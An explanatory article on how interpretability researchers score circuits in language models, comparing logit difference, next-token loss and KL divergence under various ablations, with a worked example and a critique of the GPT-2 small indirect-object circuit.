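# Logit difference versus full next-token loss as the behaviour a circuit explains

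## Circuits, ablations and the quantities used to score them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. In language models, much of this work consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. To test the claim, they disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives, usually as a single percentage. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported 87% for the most studied circuit, which is in the 2019 language model GPT-2 small.

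A circuit's score of 87 per cent could describe the gap between two candidate answers, the accuracy of next-word prediction, or the match between the circuit's whole output and the model's. A circuit can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model and how they average over prompts, so two papers may report different percentages for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

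### From prompt to prediction

The language models discussed here are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position that every later component reads from and adds to.

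Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head working at the end of a sentence can copy a name from an earlier position. MLPs are small networks that process each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a given input.

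After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which yields one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. Writing z(t) for the logit of token t, the probability is

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

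Adding the same constant to all the logits changes nothing in the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own.

Wang and colleagues studied a task they named indirect object identification, in which a model should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. The rest went to the wrong name and other tokens. An account of how the model picks Mary over John therefore doesn't explain a good part of its prediction, and whether that matters depends on what the account was meant to explain.

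### Running a circuit by itself

Since each component reads the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, one can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges. A circuit hypothesis usually also assigns a function to each part. In the sentence about Mary and John, according to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

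A subgraph does not run on its own, however. If the circuit omits the edge from one head to another, the receiving head still needs an input there, and the circuit does not specify one (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*). Researchers supply that input by ablation, which replaces the original activation with something that lacks the information the original carried. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, matches the full model on a chosen measure of the output, called the target quantity.

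Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which is simple but rather crude. Later components may rely on the average of that output as a constant offset, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts kept the grammar of the originals but used three unrelated names. The average preserves what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is.

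Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one from a run on another prompt, often a corrupted input, meaning a prompt like the original but without the key information. Shi and colleagues give the example of "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should continue with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 leaves the sentence intact and removes the constraint. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling on the grounds that a component is irrelevant if its activations carry no task-relevant information about the particular input, even if the model would run worse with zeros in their place. An activation from a random other input keeps the usual properties of such activations but has no connection with the current input, whereas zeros and averages can push the model into states it never normally enters. More recently, some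 researchers have added optimal ablation, in which an optimiser learns the constant replacement values that disturb the model's output least.

The choice of ablation can change which edges a circuit must include. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true algorithm is known. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of earlier characters that are "x". The only information the program needs from one edge into a head is the tokens' positions, which are the same on every input. Resampling therefore preserves the positions and the circuit can omit the edge, but zero ablation removes them, so the circuit must include it. Miller and colleagues argue that which circuit is correct depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, and that choosing an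 ablation in effect decides this.

The effect also appears in trained models. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the circuit of Wang and colleagues on a normalised logit difference, where 1 matches the full model. With the same circuit and target quantity, the score was 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resampling.

A second choice is how much of the model each replacement affects. Node ablation replaces a component's output for every later component that receives it. Edge ablation replaces it for only one receiver. Path ablation is finer still, treating each complete route from input to output separately, so that one component can have its normal activation on one route and a replacement on another. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes full path ablation impractical.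 To find their circuit, Wang and colleagues used a limited form called path patching, in which they replaced a head's output only along the direct routes from it to a chosen set of receivers.

The direction of the replacement also matters. In noising, researchers run the original prompt and insert corrupted activations. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and insert original activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two methods can give different results. If either of two redundant heads can produce a behaviour, corrupting one has no visible effect, while restoring one is enough to bring the behaviour back. For testing a whole circuit, the cleaner design is to run the original prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, because information about the prompt can then reach the output only through the circuit.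 Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made all the same choices of this kind.

Causal scrubbing is the strictest of these tests. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of meaningful steps and maps each step to a part of the model. One step might be "is the first number greater than 3?". If a given head computes the answer and nothing else of importance, its activation on an input beginning with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on an input beginning with 8. The algorithm starts at the output and works back along each path. It replaces each activation that has a meaning under the hypothesis with one from a randomly chosen input that agrees on that meaning, and each activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from any input. A single run can mix many inputs; in one of Redwood's tests, on a model that checks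 whether brackets balance, it combined up to 51. If the hypothesis is right, the model should on average still show the behaviour after these replacements. A wrong hypothesis can still pass. For example, if some heads work against the right answer, a hypothesis that omits them may score too well, and the researcher may not notice what else is missing from it.

### The target quantities

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer:

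LD = z(correct) − z(wrong) = ln [p(correct) / p(wrong)]

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. A logit difference of 2 means that the correct answer is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the wrong one, whatever the probabilities of the other tokens. In the sentence about the store, the logit difference measures the preference for Mary over John and is unaffected by any component that raises both names' logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda see this as an advantage, since it separates the choice between the names from the more general expectation of a name. They also like that each component's contribution to the residual stream adds to the logit difference almost linearly, which makes it possible to attribute the difference to individual components.

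To obtain a percentage, Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over prompts, for the circuit C and for the full model M, and compared the two:

logit difference recovered = 100% × mean LD(C) / mean LD(M)

Zero on this scale means that the circuit, on average, gives the two answers equal logits. Other researchers put the zero elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues subtract the score of the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated:

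normalised score = [mean LD(C) − mean LD(empty)] / [mean LD(M) − mean LD(empty)]

The two formulas should nearly agree when the corrupted prompts contain unrelated names, because the empty circuit should then favour neither answer. They differ when the wrong answer to the original prompt is the right answer to the corrupted one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses such prompt pairs and expects a positive logit difference on the original and a negative one on the corrupted version. If the model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit −4 and the circuit 2, the first formula gives 50% and the second 75%.

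Next-token loss drops the chosen wrong answer and looks at the text. It is the cross-entropy of the prediction, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next:

L = −ln p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. The corresponding percentage needs a baseline B, some damaged version of the model that marks the bottom of the scale:

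loss recovered = 100% × [mean L(B) − mean L(C)] / [mean L(B) − mean L(M)]

For its bracket model, Redwood Research used the loss of the intact model after a random shuffle of the correct labels as the baseline, rather than the more obvious choice of the model with the relevant parts ablated. The shuffled baseline is easy to beat because a confident model is often confidently wrong on shuffled labels, and its loss can be far higher than that of a constant guess based only on how common each label is. Suppose the shuffled loss is 4 nats, the full model's loss is close to 0 and the constant guess has a loss of 0.6. A hypothesis with a loss of 1.2 then recovers about 70% of the loss but predicts worse than the constant guess. One of causal scrubbing's authors later wrote of its percentages, in a comment on Redwood's own post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

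KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the circuit's output with the model's over the entire vocabulary:

KL(M‖C) = Σ p_M(t) × ln [p_M(t) / p_C(t)], where the sum runs over every token t.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters, because swapping them gives a different number. Putting the original model's distribution first is a common convention. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) follows it but sums over only the top 100 logits, so a reported "KL divergence" may not cover the whole output.

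| Quantity | What the circuit has to match | Meaning of zero | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | nothing; it is a raw score | the two answers have equal logits | any number, positive or negative |
| Logit difference recovered | the model's preference between two answers | the circuit has no average preference | below 0% and above 100% both possible |
| Next-token loss | the actual next token | probability 1 on that token | zero or more, without limit |
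| Loss recovered | the model's success at predicting the text | no better than the baseline | below 0% and above 100% both possible |
| KL divergence | the model's whole distribution | identical distributions | zero or more, without limit |

A negative logit difference recovered means the circuit favours the wrong answer, while a negative loss recovered means it predicts the text worse than the baseline does. A score above 100% does not mean the circuit is a better explanation. Some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the model's preference for the right name, so a circuit that leaves them out can prefer that name more strongly than the full model does. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one circuit found by an automated method scored 1.486, or nearly 149%, under mean ablation. Loss recovered can also exceed 100% if the circuit predicts the text better than the full model, but it has a ceiling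 because loss cannot fall below zero. If the model's own loss is already close to zero, that ceiling is barely above 100%.

KL divergence has no natural percentage scale, but it can be converted to a percentage by dividing the circuit's divergence from the model by an ablated baseline's divergence from the model, then subtracting the result from 1. This score is negative when the circuit is further from the model than the baseline is, and it cannot exceed 100% because KL divergence is never negative.

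KL divergence is never negative in theory, but its computed value can be. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, attribute this to rounding. When two distributions are almost identical, the usual formula computes a tiny number from much larger ones that nearly cancel. In three tests on GPT-2 models at standard precision, between 19% and 59% of the scores for single edges were negative or off by more than a tenth. The errors were among the smallest scores and left the thousand highest-ranked edges unchanged, so they matter mostly for deciding which minor edges to keep. KL divergence can also become infinite, if the circuit's probability for some token rounds to exactly zero while the model's does not. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for the small model Pythia-160M and therefore leaves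 KL divergence out of its main results.

### The text or the model

Loss and KL divergence both take more than two answers into account, and they are easy to confuse. Loss compares the circuit's predictions with the token that actually came next in the text, while KL divergence compares them with the model's predictions and ignores the actual next token. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 10% and the circuit gives it 20%. The circuit's loss on this token is lower than the model's, at 1.6 nats against 2.3, but the KL divergence is above zero because the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's prediction.

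The difference in next-token loss and the KL divergence are closely related. At each position, the circuit's loss minus the model's is ln [p_M / p_C], evaluated at the token that came next. KL divergence averages this quantity over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it equals the circuit's expected extra loss on text sampled from the model. Researchers mostly use text written by people or generated from templates, which the model predicts imperfectly, so the two measures may differ.

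Shi and colleagues distinguish more generally between a circuit's score on a task and its faithfulness, the degree to which it reproduces the model's behaviour. Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the gap can be large. They measured how often circuits for the indirect-object task choose the same name as GPT-2 small, counting separately the prompts that the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which has a normalised score of 0.956, matched the model's choice on more than 97% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit gave the correct name. The circuit may be a good account of how GPT-2 small succeeds at the task, but it explains few of the model's mistakes, which are too rare to have much effect on an average logit difference.

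Averaging can also hide errors that cancel out. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the distance between the model's average and the circuit's average, so a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the other half can get a perfect score. Average loss has the same problem. A reader of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed this out and suggested taking the absolute difference on each example before averaging, which is how Shi and colleagues build their measure. With percentages, the result also depends on whether one divides one average by another or averages the percentages for individual prompts. Miller and colleagues tried both on the indirect-object circuit, and the second gave substantially higher figures. Some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent, as must happen when the denominator, the model's own logit difference on that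 prompt, is close to zero. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative, so its average can be near zero only if the circuit closely matches the model on nearly every prompt.

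## A worked example in which the scores disagree

An invented vocabulary of four tokens is enough to make the measures contradict one another. Suppose that "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" could continue only with "Mary", "John", "them" or "the", and that a model and two circuits give these made-up probabilities:

| | Mary | John | them | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
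| Circuit A | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.345 |
| Circuit B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In the full model, Mary is 30 times as probable as John, so the logit difference is ln 30, or about 3.40. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) report a similar average logit difference, about 3.5, for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, which corresponds to a ratio of about 33.

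### Two circuits, two rankings

Circuit A cuts the probability of both names to a quarter. The ratio between them is still 30, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. Yet its most probable token is now "them". If the text continues with "Mary", the circuit's loss is 1.90 nats, against 0.51 for the model. The KL divergence is

0.60 ln(0.60/0.15) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.005) + 0.18 ln(0.18/0.50) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.345) ≈ 0.57 nats.

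Turning the loss into a percentage requires a baseline. If the fully ablated model gives Mary and John 0.08 each, its loss on Mary is 2.53, and

loss recovered = 100% × (2.53 − 1.90) / (2.53 − 0.51) ≈ 31%.

The 31% depends heavily on that choice of baseline. If the ablated model instead spread its probability evenly over the four tokens, its loss would be 1.39, lower than circuit A's, and circuit A would recover −58%. Neither baseline favours one name over the other, so the logit difference recovered is 100% with both.

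Circuit B gives Mary exactly the model's probability and therefore recovers 100% of the loss, whatever the baseline. But it makes John five times as probable as the model does, so the ratio of Mary's probability to John's drops to 6 and the logit difference to 1.79, about 53% of the model's. The KL divergence is about 0.06 nats, a tenth of circuit A's. Someone choosing by logit difference would pick circuit A, and someone using loss or KL divergence would pick circuit B.

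Comparing the top tokens also favours B. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) distinguishes "soft" faithfulness, the circuit's score divided by the model's, from "hard" faithfulness, which is whether the two predict the same token. It treats the hard version as closer to actual behaviour. With logit difference as the score, circuit A has perfect soft faithfulness but fails the hard test. It would pass if only the two names were allowed as answers, the rule Zhang and colleagues used when they checked whether circuits reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes on this task.

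Even with the same two tokens, the ranking can change if one subtracts probabilities instead of logits. In the invented example, the probability difference is 0.58 for the model, 0.145 for circuit A (25% of the model's) and 0.50 for circuit B (86%). *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses probability difference for tasks in which the correct and incorrect answers are not single tokens. But Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logit difference over probability for locating important components, partly because they found that probability can overlook components that hurt performance.

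As with circuit B, the logit difference in a real model can shrink substantially without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues replaced the activation along a single direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs with its value from a sentence that had the two names in the opposite order. The logit difference fell by 46.7% on average, but the model chose the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts. They still consider the effect large because three components of that strength would together change the answer.

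### Three parts of the KL divergence

The reversals follow from the way KL divergence breaks up when one sorts the tokens into two groups, the answer pair and everything else. Write P for the total probability of the two names, which is 0.62 in the model, 0.155 in circuit A and 0.70 in circuit B. Let q(t) be a name's share of that total, so that Mary's share in the model is 0.60/0.62, or 96.8%. Let r(t) be another token's share of the remaining 1 − P. Then

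p(t) = P × q(t) for a name, and p(t) = (1 − P) × r(t) for any other token.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each name's contribution to the KL divergence separates into two pieces:

p_M(t) ln [p_M(t) / p_C(t)] = P_M q_M(t) ln [P_M / P_C] + P_M q_M(t) ln [q_M(t) / q_C(t)]

The shares q_M add up to 1. Summing over both names therefore turns the first piece into P_M ln [P_M / P_C] and the second into P_M × KL(q_M‖q_C). The other tokens work the same way, with 1 − P in place of P and r in place of q. Altogether,

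KL(M‖C) = { P_M ln [P_M / P_C] + (1 − P_M) ln [(1 − P_M) / (1 − P_C)] } + P_M × KL(q_M‖q_C) + (1 − P_M) × KL(r_M‖r_C)

The part in braces compares how much probability the model and the circuit give to Mary and John together. The term with q compares how they divide that probability between the two names, and the term with r compares how they divide the rest among the other tokens. None of the three can be negative, so an error in one cannot cancel an error in another.

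This is a special case of the chain rule for KL divergence, also called relative entropy. Sarkis and Zanasi (2026), in *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy*, state the rule in the same three-part form for any two groups of outcomes. Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, proves that any measure that satisfies the rule is KL divergence times a constant, provided that the measure is zero for identical distributions, does not depend on the order in which one lists the outcomes, and meets a mild technical condition.

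Researchers already use this split in distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) separates the correct class from all the others, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend this to three parts in *CAKD*. They reweight the parts during training because the factors P and 1 − P shrink the two terms that measure how probability is divided within each group. The same factors affect a circuit's score. If the model gives 99% of its probability to the two names, a circuit's mistake in dividing the other 1% has a weight of only 0.01.

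For the two circuits, the parts in nats are:

| | Total for the pair | Mary against John | Among other tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.556 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.567 |
| Circuit B | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.00004 | 0.058 |

About 98% of circuit A's divergence comes from giving the names too little probability. About three quarters of circuit B's divergence comes from how it splits probability between the names.

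Logit difference determines only the division between Mary and John. Mary's share of the pair is

q(Mary) = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD)),

which contains neither P nor r. If a circuit matches the model's logit difference on a prompt, the middle term is zero and the other two are unconstrained. One could shrink P in circuit A towards zero, keeping the ratio at 30, and both the loss and the KL divergence would grow without limit while the logit difference recovered stayed at 100%.

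Matching the loss fixes only the probability of Mary, which in the example leaves 0.40 to be divided among the other three tokens. If nearly all of it went to John, the logit difference would fall to 0.41, or 12% of the model's. If John got almost none, the logit difference could be arbitrarily large. A KL divergence of exactly zero rules out both cases, but a small one can still allow a large change in the logit difference. John's probability in the model is only 0.02, so multiplying it by five adds little to the divergence but nearly halves the logit difference.

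### Raising both names together

The loss on Mary also separates into a part for the pair and a part for the choice within it:

L = −ln P + ln(1 + e^(−LD))

The two parts of the loss are 0.478 and 0.033 for the model, and 1.864 and 0.033 for circuit A. For circuit B they are 0.357 and 0.154, which add up to 0.511, the same as the model's loss. Circuit B puts more total probability on the names but chooses between them less well. These differences cancel exactly, so comparing the losses does not reveal the error.

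Adding a constant c to the logits of only the two names leaves the logit difference unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. But in the softmax it multiplies the exponentials for Mary and John by e^c. The odds that the next token is one of the two names, P/(1 − P), are therefore multiplied by the same factor, and the loss changes with P. Circuit A is very nearly a shift of this kind. Subtracting 2.19 from the model's logits for Mary and John gives probabilities of 0.15, 0.005, 0.40 and 0.445, which differ from circuit A's only in the split between "them" and "the".

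Adding 3 to both names' logits instead produces a third circuit, C, which gives Mary a probability of about 0.94 and John 0.03, while the other two tokens share 0.03. Circuit C also recovers 100% of the logit difference. Its loss falls to 0.06, so it recovers 122% of the loss when the baseline gives each name a probability of 0.08. Its KL divergence from the model is 0.69, because it gives the two names much more probability than the model does. By KL divergence, circuit C is a worse copy of the model than circuit A, even though C has the same top token as the model, "Mary", and A's top token is "them".

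Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for this kind of reversal in real circuits. They compared pairs of equally sized circuits that automated search methods had produced for four language-model tasks. For three tasks, they tested which circuit more often gave the model's own answer on new prompts, and for the fourth, which more often completed a year correctly. Depending on the search method, KL divergence favoured the circuit that did worse on this test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A small change in probabilities can flip an answer if two tokens are nearly tied, while a much larger change elsewhere may leave the answer unchanged. The choice of target is probably only part of the cause, because reversals also occurred when they scored circuits by logit difference or probability difference. When they restored some of the activations that ablation had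 replaced, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared, which suggests that the ablation is another cause.

Whether a score should respond to a shift in both names' logits depends on what the hypothesis is meant to explain. If it covers only the choice between Mary and John, a component that raises both logits equally is outside its scope, and circuit A may be a complete account. If it is meant to explain why the model predicts "Mary", circuit A leaves most of that prediction unexplained.

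The same omission could lower P much more under zero ablation than under mean ablation, because zero ablation removes the general push towards predicting names that mean ablation largely keeps.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference can also improve for a bad reason. Suppose that a corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles, so that the model gives John a probability of 0.60 and Mary 0.02. The logit difference in favour of Mary is then −3.40. An intervention that damages the model until every token is equally likely raises the difference to 0, which is halfway to the original +3.40 and gives a normalised score of 50%. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the same intervention would raise the loss on Mary from 3.9 to 10.8 nats. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately, to see whether the right one has risen or the wrong one has merely fallen.

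### When the measures must agree

The conflict disappears if the two names hold nearly all the probability in both the model and the circuit. When P is close to 1, the −ln P term in the loss is close to zero. The parts of the KL divergence that come from the pair's total probability and from the other tokens are also negligible, unless the circuit makes some of those other tokens vastly less probable than the model does. The rest of each measure depends only on the logit difference, so a circuit that matches the model's logit difference on a prompt will also match its loss, and the KL divergence will be close to zero.

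The percentages can still differ, because loss is not proportional to logit difference. If the two names hold all the probability, a model with a logit difference of 3.40 has a loss of 0.03, and a circuit with half that logit difference has a loss of 0.17. Against a baseline that gives each name 50%, with a loss of 0.69, the circuit recovers 80% of the loss and 50% of the logit difference. The gap widens when the model is very confident. If the model's logit difference is 10 and the circuit's is 5, the loss rises only from 0.00005 to 0.007.

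Computing the softmax over the two names alone forces P to equal 1, but the score then does not depend on the other tokens. Over the full vocabulary, P is far below 1 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The right name gets 49% of the probability on average and is typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong name, which adds only one or two percentage points. Roughly half of the probability therefore goes to other tokens.

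## The indirect-object circuit scored by logit difference

Wang and colleagues used logit difference both to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and to score it. A component that raises both names' logits equally was therefore unlikely to be included in the circuit.

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, filled with common places and objects and names from a list of 100 English first names. In each prompt, two people appear together, and then one of them gives or says something to the other. Every template comes in two name orders. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA if you include the missing last name, and the version that starts with "John and Mary" has the order BABA. A simple rule solves every prompt: list the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues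 claim that the circuit implements this rule.

### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by path patching. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with the one it makes on a prompt with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers moved the average logit difference much. Three of these copy whichever name they attend to. The researchers then used the same kind of replacement to find the earlier heads that direct this attention to Mary rather than John, and continued in this way towards the input. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

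| Group | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | copy the name they attend to, usually the right one, into the prediction |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S stands for subject) |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | detect the repetition by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | supply the induction heads with the token before each position |
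| Backup name movers | 8 | take over the copying when the name movers stop working |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Logit difference also served to work out what the groups pass to each other. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered prompts, in which the repeated name stood in a different place, or was a different name, or both. The resulting logit differences fitted a simple sum, with an average error of 7% of the normal value:

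logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Here "position" is 1 if the heads point to the right position and −1 if they point to the other name's position. "Identity" is 1 for the right name, −1 for the other name in the sentence and 0 for an unrelated name. So the S-inhibition heads mostly steer the name movers' attention away from the wrong position and, to a lesser extent, away from the wrong name.

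Each head belongs to the circuit only at particular token positions; name movers, for example, count only at the end of the sentence. The circuit makes up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position in the model. That figure leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues kept running in every test of the circuit. Replacing every MLP after the first with its average output lowers the model's logit difference to −1.1, meaning the wrong name gets the higher logit. The circuit's score therefore reflects 26 heads together with all of the model's MLPs.

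### What a logit difference of 3.56 omits

GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names. It gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of that name is only 49%. If we treat these averages as describing a single prompt, the model's loss on the right name is about 0.71 nats. Only 0.03 of that comes from the chance of picking the wrong name, and 0.68 comes from the probability given to words other than the two names. Some of this spread is sensible, since a sentence that begins "John gave a drink to" may well continue with "the dog". Still, an explanation of the logit difference covers a choice that GPT-2 small already makes almost perfectly, and leaves out nearly all of the model's next-token loss on these prompts.

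Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence into the prompts, such as "John had a good day", which mentions the repeated name a third time. The mean logit difference hardly changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the right name's probability rose from 49% to 59%. The change in logit difference can account for only about a tenth of a percentage point of that rise. The rest must come from whatever makes the model expect one of the two names, which the circuit does not explain.

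Predictions from the circuit were more accurate when the extra sentence mentioned the other name, Mary. Both names then occur twice, so a model that picks the name without a duplicate should be less reliable. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%.

GPT-2 small looks much less reliable than the 99.3% suggests when it is scored on the word it actually produces. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let it continue 300 prompts of this type and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. It succeeded on 79.7%, and on up to 85.7% when they generated the prompts with other random seeds. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 7.5% of the prompts with other objects. They found an internal feature that is active on the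 "keys" prompts, but removing it did not help. A simpler explanation may be that "the keys to" is often followed by something like "the car". The model could then still rank Mary far above John while its top word is neither, and the logit difference would not reflect the failure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts also differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

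### How the circuit got 87%

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output and measured the mean logit difference again. It was about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit typically makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the full model.

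They also tested a naive circuit for comparison. It has 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads from each of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token groups. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, a gap of about 3%. The naive circuit has half as many heads as the full circuit but comes closer to the model on this measure.

The naive circuit may score nearly perfectly on logit difference because its omissions cancel each other out. It lacks the negative name movers, which reduce the logit difference, and some of the heads that detect the repeated name, which increase it. An appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper reports that removing both negative heads from the full circuit gives a logit difference of 4.07, or 114% of the model's, and that removing one induction head as well brings it back down to 3.33.

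Backup heads cause a different problem. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. A faithfulness score cannot reveal such redundancy. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough for the task, a hypothesis that includes only one of them will get a perfect score, even though the model uses both.

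Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which damages the circuit and the model in the same way and checks whether they still agree. For a set K of heads from the circuit C, with M the full model and F the mean logit difference,

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example of the two identical circuits, the hypothesis includes only one. If K is that entire circuit, removing K leaves nothing of the hypothesis, but the model still has the other circuit, so the incompleteness is large.

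A complete circuit should have low incompleteness for every possible K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads. The 26-head circuit did well on these and the naive circuit did visibly worse, which is the main evidence that the additional heads belong in the explanation. They then searched for sets with high incompleteness. Starting with an empty K, they drew ten heads at random from the circuit, added to K the one that increased incompleteness most, and repeated this. They found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which by coincidence is also 87% of the model's logit difference. This means that when certain heads are removed, the circuit and the model differ by almost as much as the model's entire preference for the right name.

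These sets were hard to interpret. One combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and nothing in the explanation suggests why that combination should matter. The same search found similarly large values for the 13-head naive circuit, so the most demanding test does not favour the 26-head circuit over it.

Later work often uses a simpler definition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), completeness is the fraction of the normal model's score that remains when the circuit is removed, after subtracting the fully ablated model's score from both. A perfect circuit gets 0. This amounts to testing a single K, the whole circuit. It needs one experiment instead of millions and would detect the duplicate in the example above, but it would miss the mixed sets that the search found.

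In 2024, Shi and colleagues ran three statistical tests on the 26-head circuit, and it failed all of them. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the model to each outscore the other on about half of the prompts, so a circuit that is consistently weaker fails even if the gap is small. The independence test requires the rest of the model to retain no information about the task once the circuit is removed, but it retained some. The minimality test requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than an edge added at random, and some did not. Wang and colleagues had reported that every head in the circuit changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's value, but they measured each head after removing other heads that might hide its effect. Shi and colleagues removed single edges from an otherwise intact circuit, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

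The number of heads needed also depends on the experiment. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) used pairs of prompts with different answers, replaced the activations of some of GPT-2 small's heads on one prompt with their activations from the other, and measured how far this moved the logit difference towards the other prompt's answer. No single head moved it more than 7.3% of the way and no pair more than 46.6%, but a set of three reached 90%. Three heads are enough because the rest of the model keeps running and the inserted activations already contain the results of earlier steps. The experiment identifies heads that can be used to control the answer, but it does not show that those heads could produce the answer by themselves. We would also expect a jump from 7% to 90% if the heads can stand in for each other.

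### The information that the averages keep

Wang and colleagues computed the averages for their three-name prompts separately for each template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role. A general push towards names occurs on nearly all of these prompts, so it remains in the averages, while pushes towards particular names mostly cancel out.

The team first disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary two-name prompts. This was a mistake, because one name always occurs twice in those prompts. The averages no longer identified the repeated name, but they still indicated that a name was repeated, which was enough for later heads to use. Disabling the duplicate-token and induction heads therefore seemed to have little effect. The team then switched to averaging over prompts with three different names, which removed that information.

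For this task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name.

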